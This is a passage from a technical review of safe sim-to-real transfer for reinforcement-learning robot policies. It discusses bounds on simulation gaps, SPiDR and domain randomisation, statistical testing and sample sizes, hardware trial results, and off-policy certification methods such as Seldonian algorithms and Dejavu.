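Rabiei and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose a stricter limit for training. For a target of 95% with α = 0.5, the designer should train with δ = 0.01. With α = 0.9, tracking alone lowers the guarantee by 20 percentage points, so even δ = 0 misses the target and the designer has to improve the controller.

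A realistic value of L can make the guarantee vacuous here too. For small tilts and their time step of 0.05 seconds, a hovering drone's horizontal speed changes by about 0.5 m/s per step for each radian of tilt error. If random disturbances to the speed have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s per step, L is about 2 per radian. In the example with α = 0.5, the loss is then 80 percentage points instead of 4. To keep it at 4, the expected tracking errors at all steps of the run could add up to only slightly more than one degree.

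The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exact whenever the tilt matches the command. It therefore covers slow tracking but not a wrong mass or an unmodelled wind, which would need separate terms in the bound.

### What the quadrotor simulations tested

The simulated quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. It has to reach the point (9, 9) without its horizontal position exceeding 9, so the goal is on the edge of the safe set. Rabiei and colleagues varied the tracking controller's natural frequency, which determines how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second. They also varied its damping ratio, which determines how strongly it suppresses oscillations, from 0.2 to 1.

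For each combination of the controller's natural frequency and damping ratio, the same policy was run from 100 initial conditions. Runs failed only when the natural frequency was at most 5 and the damping ratio at most 0.6. Tracking errors were also largest in that range.

These results support the prediction that poor tracking makes a transferred policy less safe, but they don't test the formula. The simulated dynamics contain no noise, so two different tilts always lead to different next states, and no finite L exists. The theorem also requires a limit on the undiscounted total number of violations, whereas training kept the discounted number per step near or below 0.025. In a run of 200 steps, the training limit would permit at least five violations.

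### Why an average over simulators can understate the cost

Designers often don't know which part of the simulator is wrong. Domain randomisation deals with this by drawing physical parameters, such as mass and friction, from a chosen distribution and training one policy in all the resulting simulators. It is popular because designers can run thousands of simulators in parallel and keep their usual learning algorithm. With a safety constraint, the standard version requires the *average* cost over the simulators to stay within the limit.

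A policy can meet its safety limit on average across simulators and still exceed it in some of them. For example, the tank policy with a margin of 0.134 has a limit of 5 violations per 100 steps. Its expected number of violations is 1.0, 2.6, 4.8 or 7.3 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 or 0.08, respectively. If the designer weights the four noise levels equally, the average is 3.9 and the policy passes. But if the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the policy exceeds its limit by almost half.

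The real system can also differ from every simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example with two actions. Each action leads permanently either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, or to a state where both are 0. Suppose the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality, while for the second action these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51.

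With γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 50.49, the first action exactly meets the limit in simulation. It also earns more reward, so training selects it, but its real cost is 51.48, about 2% over the limit. Only the second action is safe in reality. The simulators all have the same error, so drawing more of them wouldn't reveal the violation.

Widening the range of parameters doesn't necessarily help either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car on a model without tyre forces and tested it on one with them. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the transferred policy safe. Training against the worst model, as in robust constrained decision processes, avoids the problem with averages but still can't account for an effect that is missing from every model.

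### Charging for the gap

SPiDR is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It keeps the randomised simulators but adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators seem unreliable. The theory behind it measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which counts how far predictions are from each other. As and colleagues prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL_C/(1 − γ)) × average Wasserstein gap.

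The second average is over the simulators and the states and actions the policy visits in them. L_C bounds how fast the expected future cost on the real system changes with the state. A small prediction error therefore matters little if nearby states have similar future costs.

L_C must be finite, so the cost in the tank example is set to rise linearly from 0 at a level of 0.9 to 1 at a level of 1. For the policy with r = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, L_C is at most about 21. Leaving out the 0.02x term creates an average gap of 0.015, so the Wasserstein bound allows about 31 units of extra cost, compared with 92 for the total variation bound. The actual increase is about 0.4, so the Wasserstein bound is still very loose.

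SPiDR's theory turns the bound into a training rule by adding a penalty to the cost of each step, based on the largest Wasserstein gap between any simulator and the real system for that state and action. If the average penalised cost is within the limit, the real cost is too, because the penalties total at least as much as the gap can add to the cost.

In the two-action example, L_C is 100 and the Wasserstein gap is 0.01, so a penalty of γL_C times the gap is 0.99. This penalty raises the cost of the second action from 49.50 to exactly the limit of 50.49, so the second action still qualifies, while the first is excluded. As and colleagues also multiply the penalty by 1/(1 − γ), which raises it to 99 here, and no policy would qualify. Their theorem remains valid with the larger penalty, but it is more conservative than necessary.

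### From the theorem to the algorithm

Nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real system, because it depends on the distance between the simulators and reality. The algorithm uses the disagreement among simulators instead:

1. Draw a set of simulators and run the policy in each of them.
2. At each step, ask n further simulators to predict the next state from the same state and action.
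3. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, and add the variances to get the disagreement v.
4. Record the cost as c + λv, where λ is a weight chosen by the designer.
5. Train the policy on these costs with any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes.

If the tank simulators follow x_next = ax + u with different values of a between 0.98 and 1.02, their predictions differ more as the level rises. The disagreement is more than three times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, so the penalty favours a lower level. In a simulated cart-pole, As and colleagues found the most disagreement near the upright position, where a small push can completely change the outcome.

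But disagreement only reveals errors in the parts of the model that the designer thought to vary. If every simulator of the tank uses a = 1, their predictions differ only by the simulated noise, so the penalty is the same at every level. The error from the missing 0.02x, however, grows with the level.

As and colleagues' analysis of the estimate reflects this limitation. Under several assumptions, they prove that the Wasserstein gap is, with high probability, at most

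C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

Here ε bounds how far the real dynamics and each simulator are from the average simulator in Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms, apart from slowly growing logarithmic factors, but not the ε term. The analysis also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, so a large enough λ can make λv cover all four terms. Choosing that λ in advance would require knowing ε, which depends on the unknown real system.

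In practice, As and colleagues choose λ partly by testing on the real robot. They first pick a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost, then start with the largest value and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first trial is therefore safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience with the simulator.

The theorem also assumes that the expected future cost changes smoothly with the state. In both robot tasks the cost jumps at a boundary, for example when the car touches an obstacle, so the expected future cost generally jumps there too and L_C isn't finite. The robot results therefore support the algorithm but don't demonstrate the theorem.

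### SPiDR's results in simulation and on robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks in which the test dynamics differed from the training dynamics. The robots in four of these tasks were a cart-pole, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single simulator met it in none. In every task, the average penalty also exceeded the measured difference in cost between training and test. This comparison is possible only when a second simulator takes the place of the real system.

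The method adds little computation. In the three tasks used to test different numbers of predictions n, the cost stayed within the limit when n was eight or more, and training took only slightly longer for values up to 32.

They then trained policies in simulation for two real robots, a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. They ran five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

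SPiDR met the limit on both real robots. Domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR also performed better on the car, because the policies from domain randomisation often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of performance between simulation and the robot.

RAMU, a robust method that accounts for model uncertainty during learning, followed the commands in only 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. SPiDR had an advantage in this comparison because RAMU trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

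They also tried the simpler remedy that the accumulation bound suggests, a stricter cost limit in simulation. This reduced the cost on the real car but didn't bring it within the limit, even when the simulated limit was 0, partly because the learning algorithm failed to find a zero-cost policy in the simulator. Lowering the limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR's penalty is concentrated where the simulators disagree.

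### A gap that shrinks with real data

These guarantees assume a fixed simulation gap, but a policy that observes the real system can learn which of its simulators that system resembles. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a neural network to summarise recorded transitions as a short vector, called a latent embedding, that describes the current environment. The policy receives this vector along with the state, so it can act differently on a heavy robot than on a light one.

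After N real transitions, the estimated embedding differs from the correct one by an average distance of ε(N). Han and Feng bound the expected cost by

d + L_c·ε(N),

where L_c limits how much the cost changes with the embedding. As N grows, ε(N) shrinks to zero and the cost limit from training applies again.

The benefit is easy to calculate for the tank. Suppose liquid enters at an unknown constant rate, which the policy estimates and cancels. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the typical error in the estimate after N transitions is 0.05/√N. For the policy with a margin of 0.134, underestimating the rate by this amount raises the expected cost per 100 steps from 1.0 to about 7 when the estimate uses 4 transitions, 1.6 when it uses 100 and 1.05 when it uses 10,000.

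However, the bound covers only the error in identifying the environment. Han and Feng assume that the real environment lies within the range of the simulators and that the policy meets its limit once it has the correct embedding, and more real data can't help if either assumption fails. The first fails if an effect is missing from every simulator. The second can fail if training limits only the average cost over simulators, as in the tank example with four noise levels.

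The bound is also weakest at the start of deployment, when the policy has the least data. To compensate, Han and Feng make the policy more cautious at first. Their method predicts a distribution of future costs for each action and starts by evaluating the action by the distribution's upper tail. As data accumulate, the evaluation includes more of the ordinary outcomes.

The expected cost stays within the limit if this caution reduces it by at least L_c·ε(N). Han and Feng prove that a suitable level of caution exists once N exceeds some minimum, so the theorem gives no guarantee until then. They also use simulations to estimate L_c, ε(N) and the reduction in cost, so errors in the simulators affect the choice of caution level.

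The method was tested on a navigation task and on driving in a line of cars. The "deployment" environments were also simulations, with parameters that partly fell outside the training ranges. The table shows the average results in these environments.

| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent embedding with adjustable caution | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |
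| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Training against false observations | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| Single simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |

All five methods averaged a navigation cost below 10 during training, so training cost did little to distinguish the policies that would remain safe. The embedding accounted for most of the improvement in navigation. Without the extra caution, the cost was 10.1, just above the limit, and the reward was 54.

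SPiDR's average of 11.2 has a reported spread of 1.65, so it may not be a clear violation. As and colleagues reported that SPiDR met the limit in the same navigation task, but they increased the robot's mass by at most 5%, while Han and Feng tested up to double the mass. Training against false observations was also at a disadvantage, because it prepares a policy for sensor errors, whereas these tests changed the dynamics.

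Han and Feng assume that the real environment stays the same while the policy gathers data. If a road changes from dry to icy, the earlier transitions no longer describe the environment, and the policy may have become less cautious because of them. They suggest adding a detector for such changes in future work.

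## How well do tests in simulation predict safety on real machines?

Bounds on the simulation gap are usually too loose to show that a policy is safe, so designers also run tests, many in a simulator and a few on the real machine. They can run enough simulated tests to measure small failure rates precisely, but those rates may not hold on the real machine.

### What a series of failure-free runs proves

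A scenario is one complete test run, with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If a policy fails in a fraction p of scenarios and the designer draws n scenarios independently, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. For any p above 1%, this is less than 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 successes in a row, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

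To claim a failure probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the designer needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

| Highest failure probability allowed by the claim | Successes needed at 95% confidence | Successes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

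Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more. If the designer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the test requires 473 runs instead of 299.

The confidence level measures how reliably the test rejects unsafe policies, not the probability that a passing policy is safe. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time still has almost a 5% chance of passing 299 scenarios. If a designer tests twenty such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

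The claim also applies only to the simulator and the distribution of scenarios in the test. Suppose the tank's policy has ρ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.324. If the simulator uses normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the tank overflows in about one in 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps, so the policy will almost certainly pass the test. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the tank overflows in about 20% of real runs.

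### Training and testing in turn

Statistical model checking verifies a system by random sampling, with a stated error tolerance ε and confidence 1 − δ. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) used it to test 25 published policies for simulated robots, with ε = δ = 1%. Only 6 passed a test for avoiding unsafe states such as falls. The researchers also built a training loop around the test that adds every failed scenario to the training set.

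Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extend this loop to enlarge the region of starting states from which a policy is safe:

1. Start with a linear model, s_next = As + Ba, and a linear policy, a = Fs, where s is the state and a the action. An optimiser finds F and a matrix P such that sᵀPs shrinks at every step. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid that the linear system never leaves, and the optimiser chooses it to respect the limits on states and actions.
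2. Train a neural network in a nonlinear simulator, from starting states in this ellipsoid. An evolution strategy makes random changes to the network's parameters, in pairs of opposite sign, and runs each altered network in the hardest scenarios found so far. It then moves the parameters in the directions that scored better.
3. Test the network on new scenarios with starting states spread evenly over the ellipsoid. If any run breaks a constraint or earns too little reward, add it to the training scenarios, train again and restart the test.
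4. Once the network passes, enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and return to step 2. If no network passes on the larger ellipsoid, restore the last successful one and stop enlarging that axis.

The process ends when no axis can grow further. The evolution strategy scores whole runs instead of single steps. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which uses the same training and testing protocol, describes whole-run scoring as an advantage at high control rates, where consecutive states are almost identical and reinforcement learning struggles.

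The final region was 6.14 times as large as the starting region for a cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. The difference is mostly due to dimension, since the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. If the factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, both ellipsoids became about 57% longer per dimension on average.

### What the enlarged region guarantees

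The original region has a mathematical certificate that the linear policy keeps the linear model safe forever from every state inside it, but this model leaves out nonlinear effects and disturbances. The enlarged region has only a statistical certificate for the neural network. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of randomly chosen scenarios lead to a constraint violation or too little reward within a fixed number of steps. The test uses the nonlinear simulator, so it covers effects that the linear model omits, but some starting states may still be unsafe.

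The test checks that runs starting in the enlarged region stay within the constraints for a limited time. It does not check that they stay in the region, so a safety filter could not use the region as its recoverable set without further proof.

The 1% is also an average over volume. In twelve dimensions, only 0.02% of an ellipsoid's volume lies less than halfway from its centre to its edge. A policy could fail from every state in that region, including those near hover, and still have a good chance of passing. This is unlikely in practice because runs that start near the edge usually pass through the middle on the way to the target. But a designer who cares about particular starting states should sample them more often.

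Repeated testing creates another risk, because a bad policy may eventually pass by luck. If the loop tests 100 policies on 459 scenarios each, and every policy has a failure probability just over 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The test in *SMC-ES* required well over 1,000 successes in a row for the same ε and δ. A policy that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so repeated testing adds much less risk at that sample size.

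Curcio and colleagues also tested four policies trained with versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. None passed, even in the original region, where their estimated violation probabilities were 3–14% for the cart-pole and 5–48% for the quadrotor. However, the evolution strategy used far more computation. For the quadrotor, it ran for about 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, while the reinforcement-learning policies trained for about 10 hours on one core.

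### From simulation to a real cart-pole and quadrotor

On the real machines, Curcio and colleagues compared the linear policy with two neural networks that had passed the test, one of which had trained with random errors in its observations and actions. The cart-pole started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target and ran for 1,000 steps (20 seconds). The table gives the settling time in steps, first in still air and then with a powerful fan on.

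| Policy | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.28 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 953 / 922 | 1,000 / 969 | 967 / 118 |
| Network | 770 / 910 | 699 / 948 | 941 / 1,000 |
| Network trained with noise | 58 / 72 | 72 / 86 | 85 / 62 |

Training with noise made a large and consistent difference. The linear policy's settling time fell from 967 steps to 118 when the fan was on, which suggests that settling time can vary greatly between runs. The tables also report settling times, rewards and tracking errors but not constraint violations, so the measurements concern performance more than safety.

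Results in a more detailed simulator, Gazebo, did little to predict how much the three policies would differ on the real quadrotor. The drone's manufacturer had configured Gazebo to resemble the drone, and the policies performed about equally well there. In a real flight cage, the linear policy took longer to complete the course, and it failed when the fan was on. The network trained with noise had the lowest average tracking error with and without the fan. The other network was faster but less accurate.

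Curcio and colleagues compared networks from the first and final stages of enlargement to find out whether the size of the region predicts a policy's quality. On the cart-pole, the first-stage network trained without noise failed to balance the pole. The one trained with noise succeeded but was less stable than its final version. On the quadrotor, which they used for this comparison only in the Gazebo simulator, neither first-stage network completed the course.

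The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to a real machine. A policy that can recover from more states can plausibly tolerate larger disturbances. But the final networks had also trained for longer and on more scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region size. Two systems are also too few to establish a general rule, and one first-stage network succeeded. The first-stage networks that failed had passed the statistical test, so passing it on a small region is not enough to ensure transfer.

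### An intermediate stage between simulation and deployment

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), Hsu, Ren and colleagues add a stage between basic simulation and the real world. Their four-legged robot must cross a furnished room using a camera. A performance policy steers it to the goal, while a backup policy keeps it away from obstacles. A neural network predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the predicted distance is below a threshold, such as 10 cm, the backup policy takes over. Because the network learns from distances, it can learn from near misses as well as collisions.

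In the "Sim" stage, both policies learn in 500 rooms with randomly placed furniture. In the "Lab" stage, the performance policy adapts to 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts while the backup policy protects it. The Lab is supposed to be a safe, realistic test site, but the method needs hundreds of rooms, so Hsu and colleagues simulated this stage too.

In three versions of a simpler simulated task, skipping the Sim stage increased violations in the Lab by 60%, 11% and 65%. Skipping the Lab stage increased the share of unsuccessful test runs by 16%, 8% and 14%.

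The Lab stage also provides a guarantee for rooms the robot has never seen. At the start of each run, the performance policy receives a random vector that affects its route. Lab training changes the distribution of this vector from P₀ to P but leaves the neural networks unchanged. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") then limits how much the policy's success can depend on the particular rooms used in training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N Lab rooms,

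success in new rooms ≥ success in Lab rooms − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Lab training leaves the distribution unchanged. With δ = 0.01 and a divergence of zero, the formula subtracts 7 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19 for 100 rooms. If training raises the divergence to 20, the formula subtracts 12 points for 1,000 rooms. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this formula.

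A direct test in 1,000 additional rooms would require a deduction of only about 5 points at the same confidence level, but the PAC-Bayes bound allows the same rooms to be used for both training and certification.

| Result | Guaranteed rate | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| Avoided collisions | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

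The results on the real robot come from 30 runs, three in each of ten locations in a university building. They are above the guaranteed rates, and Hsu and colleagues say they validate the guarantees. This claim is too strong for reaching the goal. The robot succeeded in 23 of 30 runs, and even if the runs were independent, a true success rate as low as 61%, which is below the guaranteed rate, would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. For avoiding collisions, the corresponding lower limit is 72%, just above the guaranteed rate.

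The theorem assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so it does not account for differences between simulation and reality. The guarantee is also modest, since it allows a collision in 29% of runs.

### Completing the task unsafely

A policy can keep its success rate on real hardware and still become less safe. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write that task success can hide safety failures, including exceeded force limits and lost opportunities for recovery.

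The usual measures of success often don't cover unsafe behavior. A policy for moving a cup may count as successful if the cup reaches its destination, no matter how hard the robot gripped it. In a small hardware test, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked household tasks against separate safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it. In simulation, 6–21% of the successful runs by policies trained on these tasks broke a rule. Two policies had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but one broke a rule in 23.8% of all runs and the other in 17.5%.

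Peng and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot arm, in scenes that roughly matched the simulated ones. The policies broke safety rules there too, but the results agreed only partly with those from simulation. They conclude that simulation gives a useful but imperfect indication of safety problems on real machines.

A policy can learn unsafe behaviour from a simulator. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a robot learned to lift people from a bed into a wheelchair. The simulated chair was fixed to the floor, so some policies pushed against it with forces that would have tipped a real chair. The researchers solved this by making the chair larger in the simulator's collision model, which kept the real robot from touching it. The real robot also stopped often while lowering a person, because several joints were close to their torque or position limits.

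*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares pairs of simulated and real runs. Every policy's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10. One policy put an object in a bin in all 9 simulated runs but in only 3 of 9 real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to knock out of place. The simulator predicted the ranking of the policies better than their success rates, so it was more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating how often they would fail.

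A loss of recovery margin is especially easy to miss because nothing goes wrong during the test. Suppose wear reduces the capacity of the tank's pump from 0.2 to 0.1 per step. With ρ = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.05, the policy needs more than 0.1 only about once in 2,000 steps, so most test runs look normal. But if a faulty valve adds 0.12 per step, more than the worn pump can remove, the tank overflows. Recording the pump's maximum output could reveal the wear, which a pass-or-fail test would probably miss.

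### What a few dozen hardware trials can establish

The sample-size formula also applies to tests on real machines. For a given number of runs, the table shows the highest failure probability consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

| Real runs | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Ten successful runs in a row are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 successful runs in a row, or about 250 hours at five minutes each. Lowering it to one in a million would take more than 28 years.

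These limits assume that the runs are independent. In one of Hsu and colleagues' rooms, the robot failed to reach its goal in all three runs because the backup policy kept steering it away from the centre. If the room largely determines the result, 30 runs in ten rooms provide little more information than ten runs. Ten rooms without a failure would then support a limit of 26% rather than 9.5%.

Small samples also make it hard to compare policies. In the same rooms, Hsu and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 26 of 30 runs, compared with 20 of 30 for an earlier method. If both methods were equally safe and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

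Small samples are better at exposing serious problems. A policy that fails 20% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. A few failures can also cast doubt on a guarantee from simulation. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of two or more failures in 30 independent runs is only 3.6%.

Designers can find problems sooner by testing in difficult conditions, as Curcio and colleagues did with a fan. The linear policy completed the drone course in still air but failed in the fan's wind. To estimate the failure rate in normal use from such a result, a designer would also need to know how often the drone will encounter wind that strong.

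## Can real data from the baseline certify a new policy before it acts?

A hardware trial puts the machine at risk, because the new policy has to run before anyone knows whether it is safe. The baseline is already running, and its log reflects real gusts, wear and sensor errors that a simulator may lack. If the baseline sometimes takes the actions that the new policy would take, the log also contains evidence about how the new policy would perform.

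### Reweighting the baseline's runs

Importance weighting extracts this evidence by giving every recorded action the weight

w = (candidate's probability of the action) / (baseline's probability of the action).

Suppose a tank policy chooses at each step between holding the level and filling. The baseline fills on 20% of steps, and the candidate would fill on 50%. A fill causes an overflow 10% of the time, and a hold never does. In 1,000 recorded steps, the baseline fills about 200 times and causes about 20 overflows. The candidate would fill 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often, so each recorded fill gets a weight of 2.5. The estimate for the candidate is therefore 20 × 2.5/1,000 = 0.05 overflows per step, which matches its true rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

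The calculation uses no model of the tank. The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and the tank's responses, but the tank follows the same law under both policies, so its response probabilities cancel in the ratio.

Over several steps, the weights multiply. An action can't affect costs that came before it, so the cost at step t needs only the weights up to t:

estimated cost = average over runs of Σ γ^t · (w₀w₁…w_t) · c_t.

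This is per-decision importance sampling, and its expected value is exactly the candidate's expected cost.

### Why the weights explode

A typical 100-step run of the baseline has 80 holds, each with weight 0.625, and 20 fills. The run's weight, which is the product of its step weights, is about 4 billionths. A run with 50 fills, which is typical of the candidate, has a weight of about 5 billion, but the baseline produces 50 or more fills only about once in 50 billion runs. The run weights average 1 over all possible runs, but almost every run in a real log would have a weight close to zero.

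*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that such weights pull the estimate towards zero, and treats underestimating a reward as preferable to overestimating it. Underestimating a safety cost is dangerous, because it makes an unsafe candidate look safer than it is. Rare, huge weights also make confidence intervals hard to calculate, as *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains. Dividing by the sum of the weights can reduce the variance considerably, but according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) it introduces a bias.

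The problem is much smaller if the candidate stays close to the baseline. A candidate that copies the baseline 90% of the time and otherwise follows the new policy fills on 23% of steps. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of its weight is 0.87, compared with about 5 billion for the original candidate.

If the baseline never takes an action, its log contains no evidence about that action. The tank's set-point baseline always issues the same command at a given level, so the operator has to randomise it first. Suppose the operator adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each command. With tank noise of 0.05, this raises the required margin by about 8%. After 100 steps, the weight for a candidate with a set-point 0.004 higher has a manageable standard deviation of 1.3, but for a set-point 0.01 higher it is 23. Reducing the margin from 0.134 to 0.095 would therefore take about ten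 changes of 0.004, each with its own test.

### High-confidence policy improvement

A safety decision needs a confidence bound as well as an estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calculates a lower bound on a policy's expected reward from runs of other policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same authors, turns this bound into a test. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that performance with probability at most δ.

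The version in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in steps of 10%. It then uses the remaining data to calculate a lower bound on each mixture's performance and returns the mixture with the highest bound. The bound comes from Student's t-test, which is less conservative than exact methods but assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is doubtful when a few runs have very large weights. Some settings in the experiments corresponded to a confidence of only 10% or zero, so those results provide little evidence about performance at the confidence a safety test needs.

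*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weights with estimates from a learned model, which can reduce the variance of importance sampling. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, this method found much larger improvements than importance sampling alone, mainly because importance sampling could not accept candidate policies that differed much from the baseline.

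Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the approach to other kinds of machine learning and other constraints. According to UMass Amherst, they named the resulting algorithms Seldonian after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method and describes the usual procedure. The algorithm splits the data, selects a candidate with one part and uses the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the constraint violation. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

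A Seldonian algorithm protects only against harms that someone has specified. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explicitly excludes from its scope undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate one already trained by a different algorithm.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee because every test has its own chance of error. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally gave an error bound of 2δ over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds.

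### Dejavu's test for one candidate

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present a method called Dejavu that tests an unlimited series of policies trained in simulation. Each test goes as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from it, then freeze the candidate.
2. Run the baseline on the real system and calculate a weighted cost X for each run.
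3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average of X.
4. Promote the candidate to baseline if the bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded steps, is within the cost limit. Otherwise collect more runs, and refuse the candidate if the data budget runs out.

The candidate acts on the real system only after it passes the test. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail, which wastes data but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

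For a run of H steps, the weighted cost is

X = Σ γ^t · min(w₀w₁…w_t, ρ_max) · c_t.

The clip ρ_max limits the influence of any one run. If the cost per step is at most 1, X lies between 0 and ρ_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). The allowance for later costs is γ^H/(1 − γ), which is about 0.004 for γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000. It rises to about 37 for H = 100, so short recordings are useful only if costs stop when the run ends.

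Clipping each step's weight separately would also bound X, but it can make X understate the cost of a bad candidate. If each weight is clipped at 1, X cannot exceed the baseline's cost in the same run, however much higher the candidate's cost would be.

### A bound that remains valid at every sample size

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance. An operator who recalculates it after every run and stops at the first pass gives an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu avoids this with a betting argument. Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value and m the highest average Y that the cost limit permits. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the true average is below m. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by

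1 + λ(m − Y),

where the gambler chooses the bet λ before seeing Y. If the true average is m or higher, these bets are fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a probability α of ever reaching £1/α. So reaching that amount is strong evidence that the cost is within the limit, no matter when it happens.

Suppose X is at most 10, the limit after the allowance is 2, and α = 0.01. Then m = 0.2, and the gambler needs £100. Dejavu caps the bet at 0.625. At that bet, a run with X = 1.5 multiplies the money by 1.031, so 150 such runs in a row would be enough to reach £100. A run with X = 4 multiplies it by 0.875, which cancels the gains from about four runs with X = 1.5.

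### Spreading the error over an unlimited series

Dejavu divides a fixed error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, because using the same α for every test would eventually exhaust any budget. Each baseline receives one share for all the tests made on its log. Dejavu fixes how to divide this share before collecting the log, because the tests reuse the same data.

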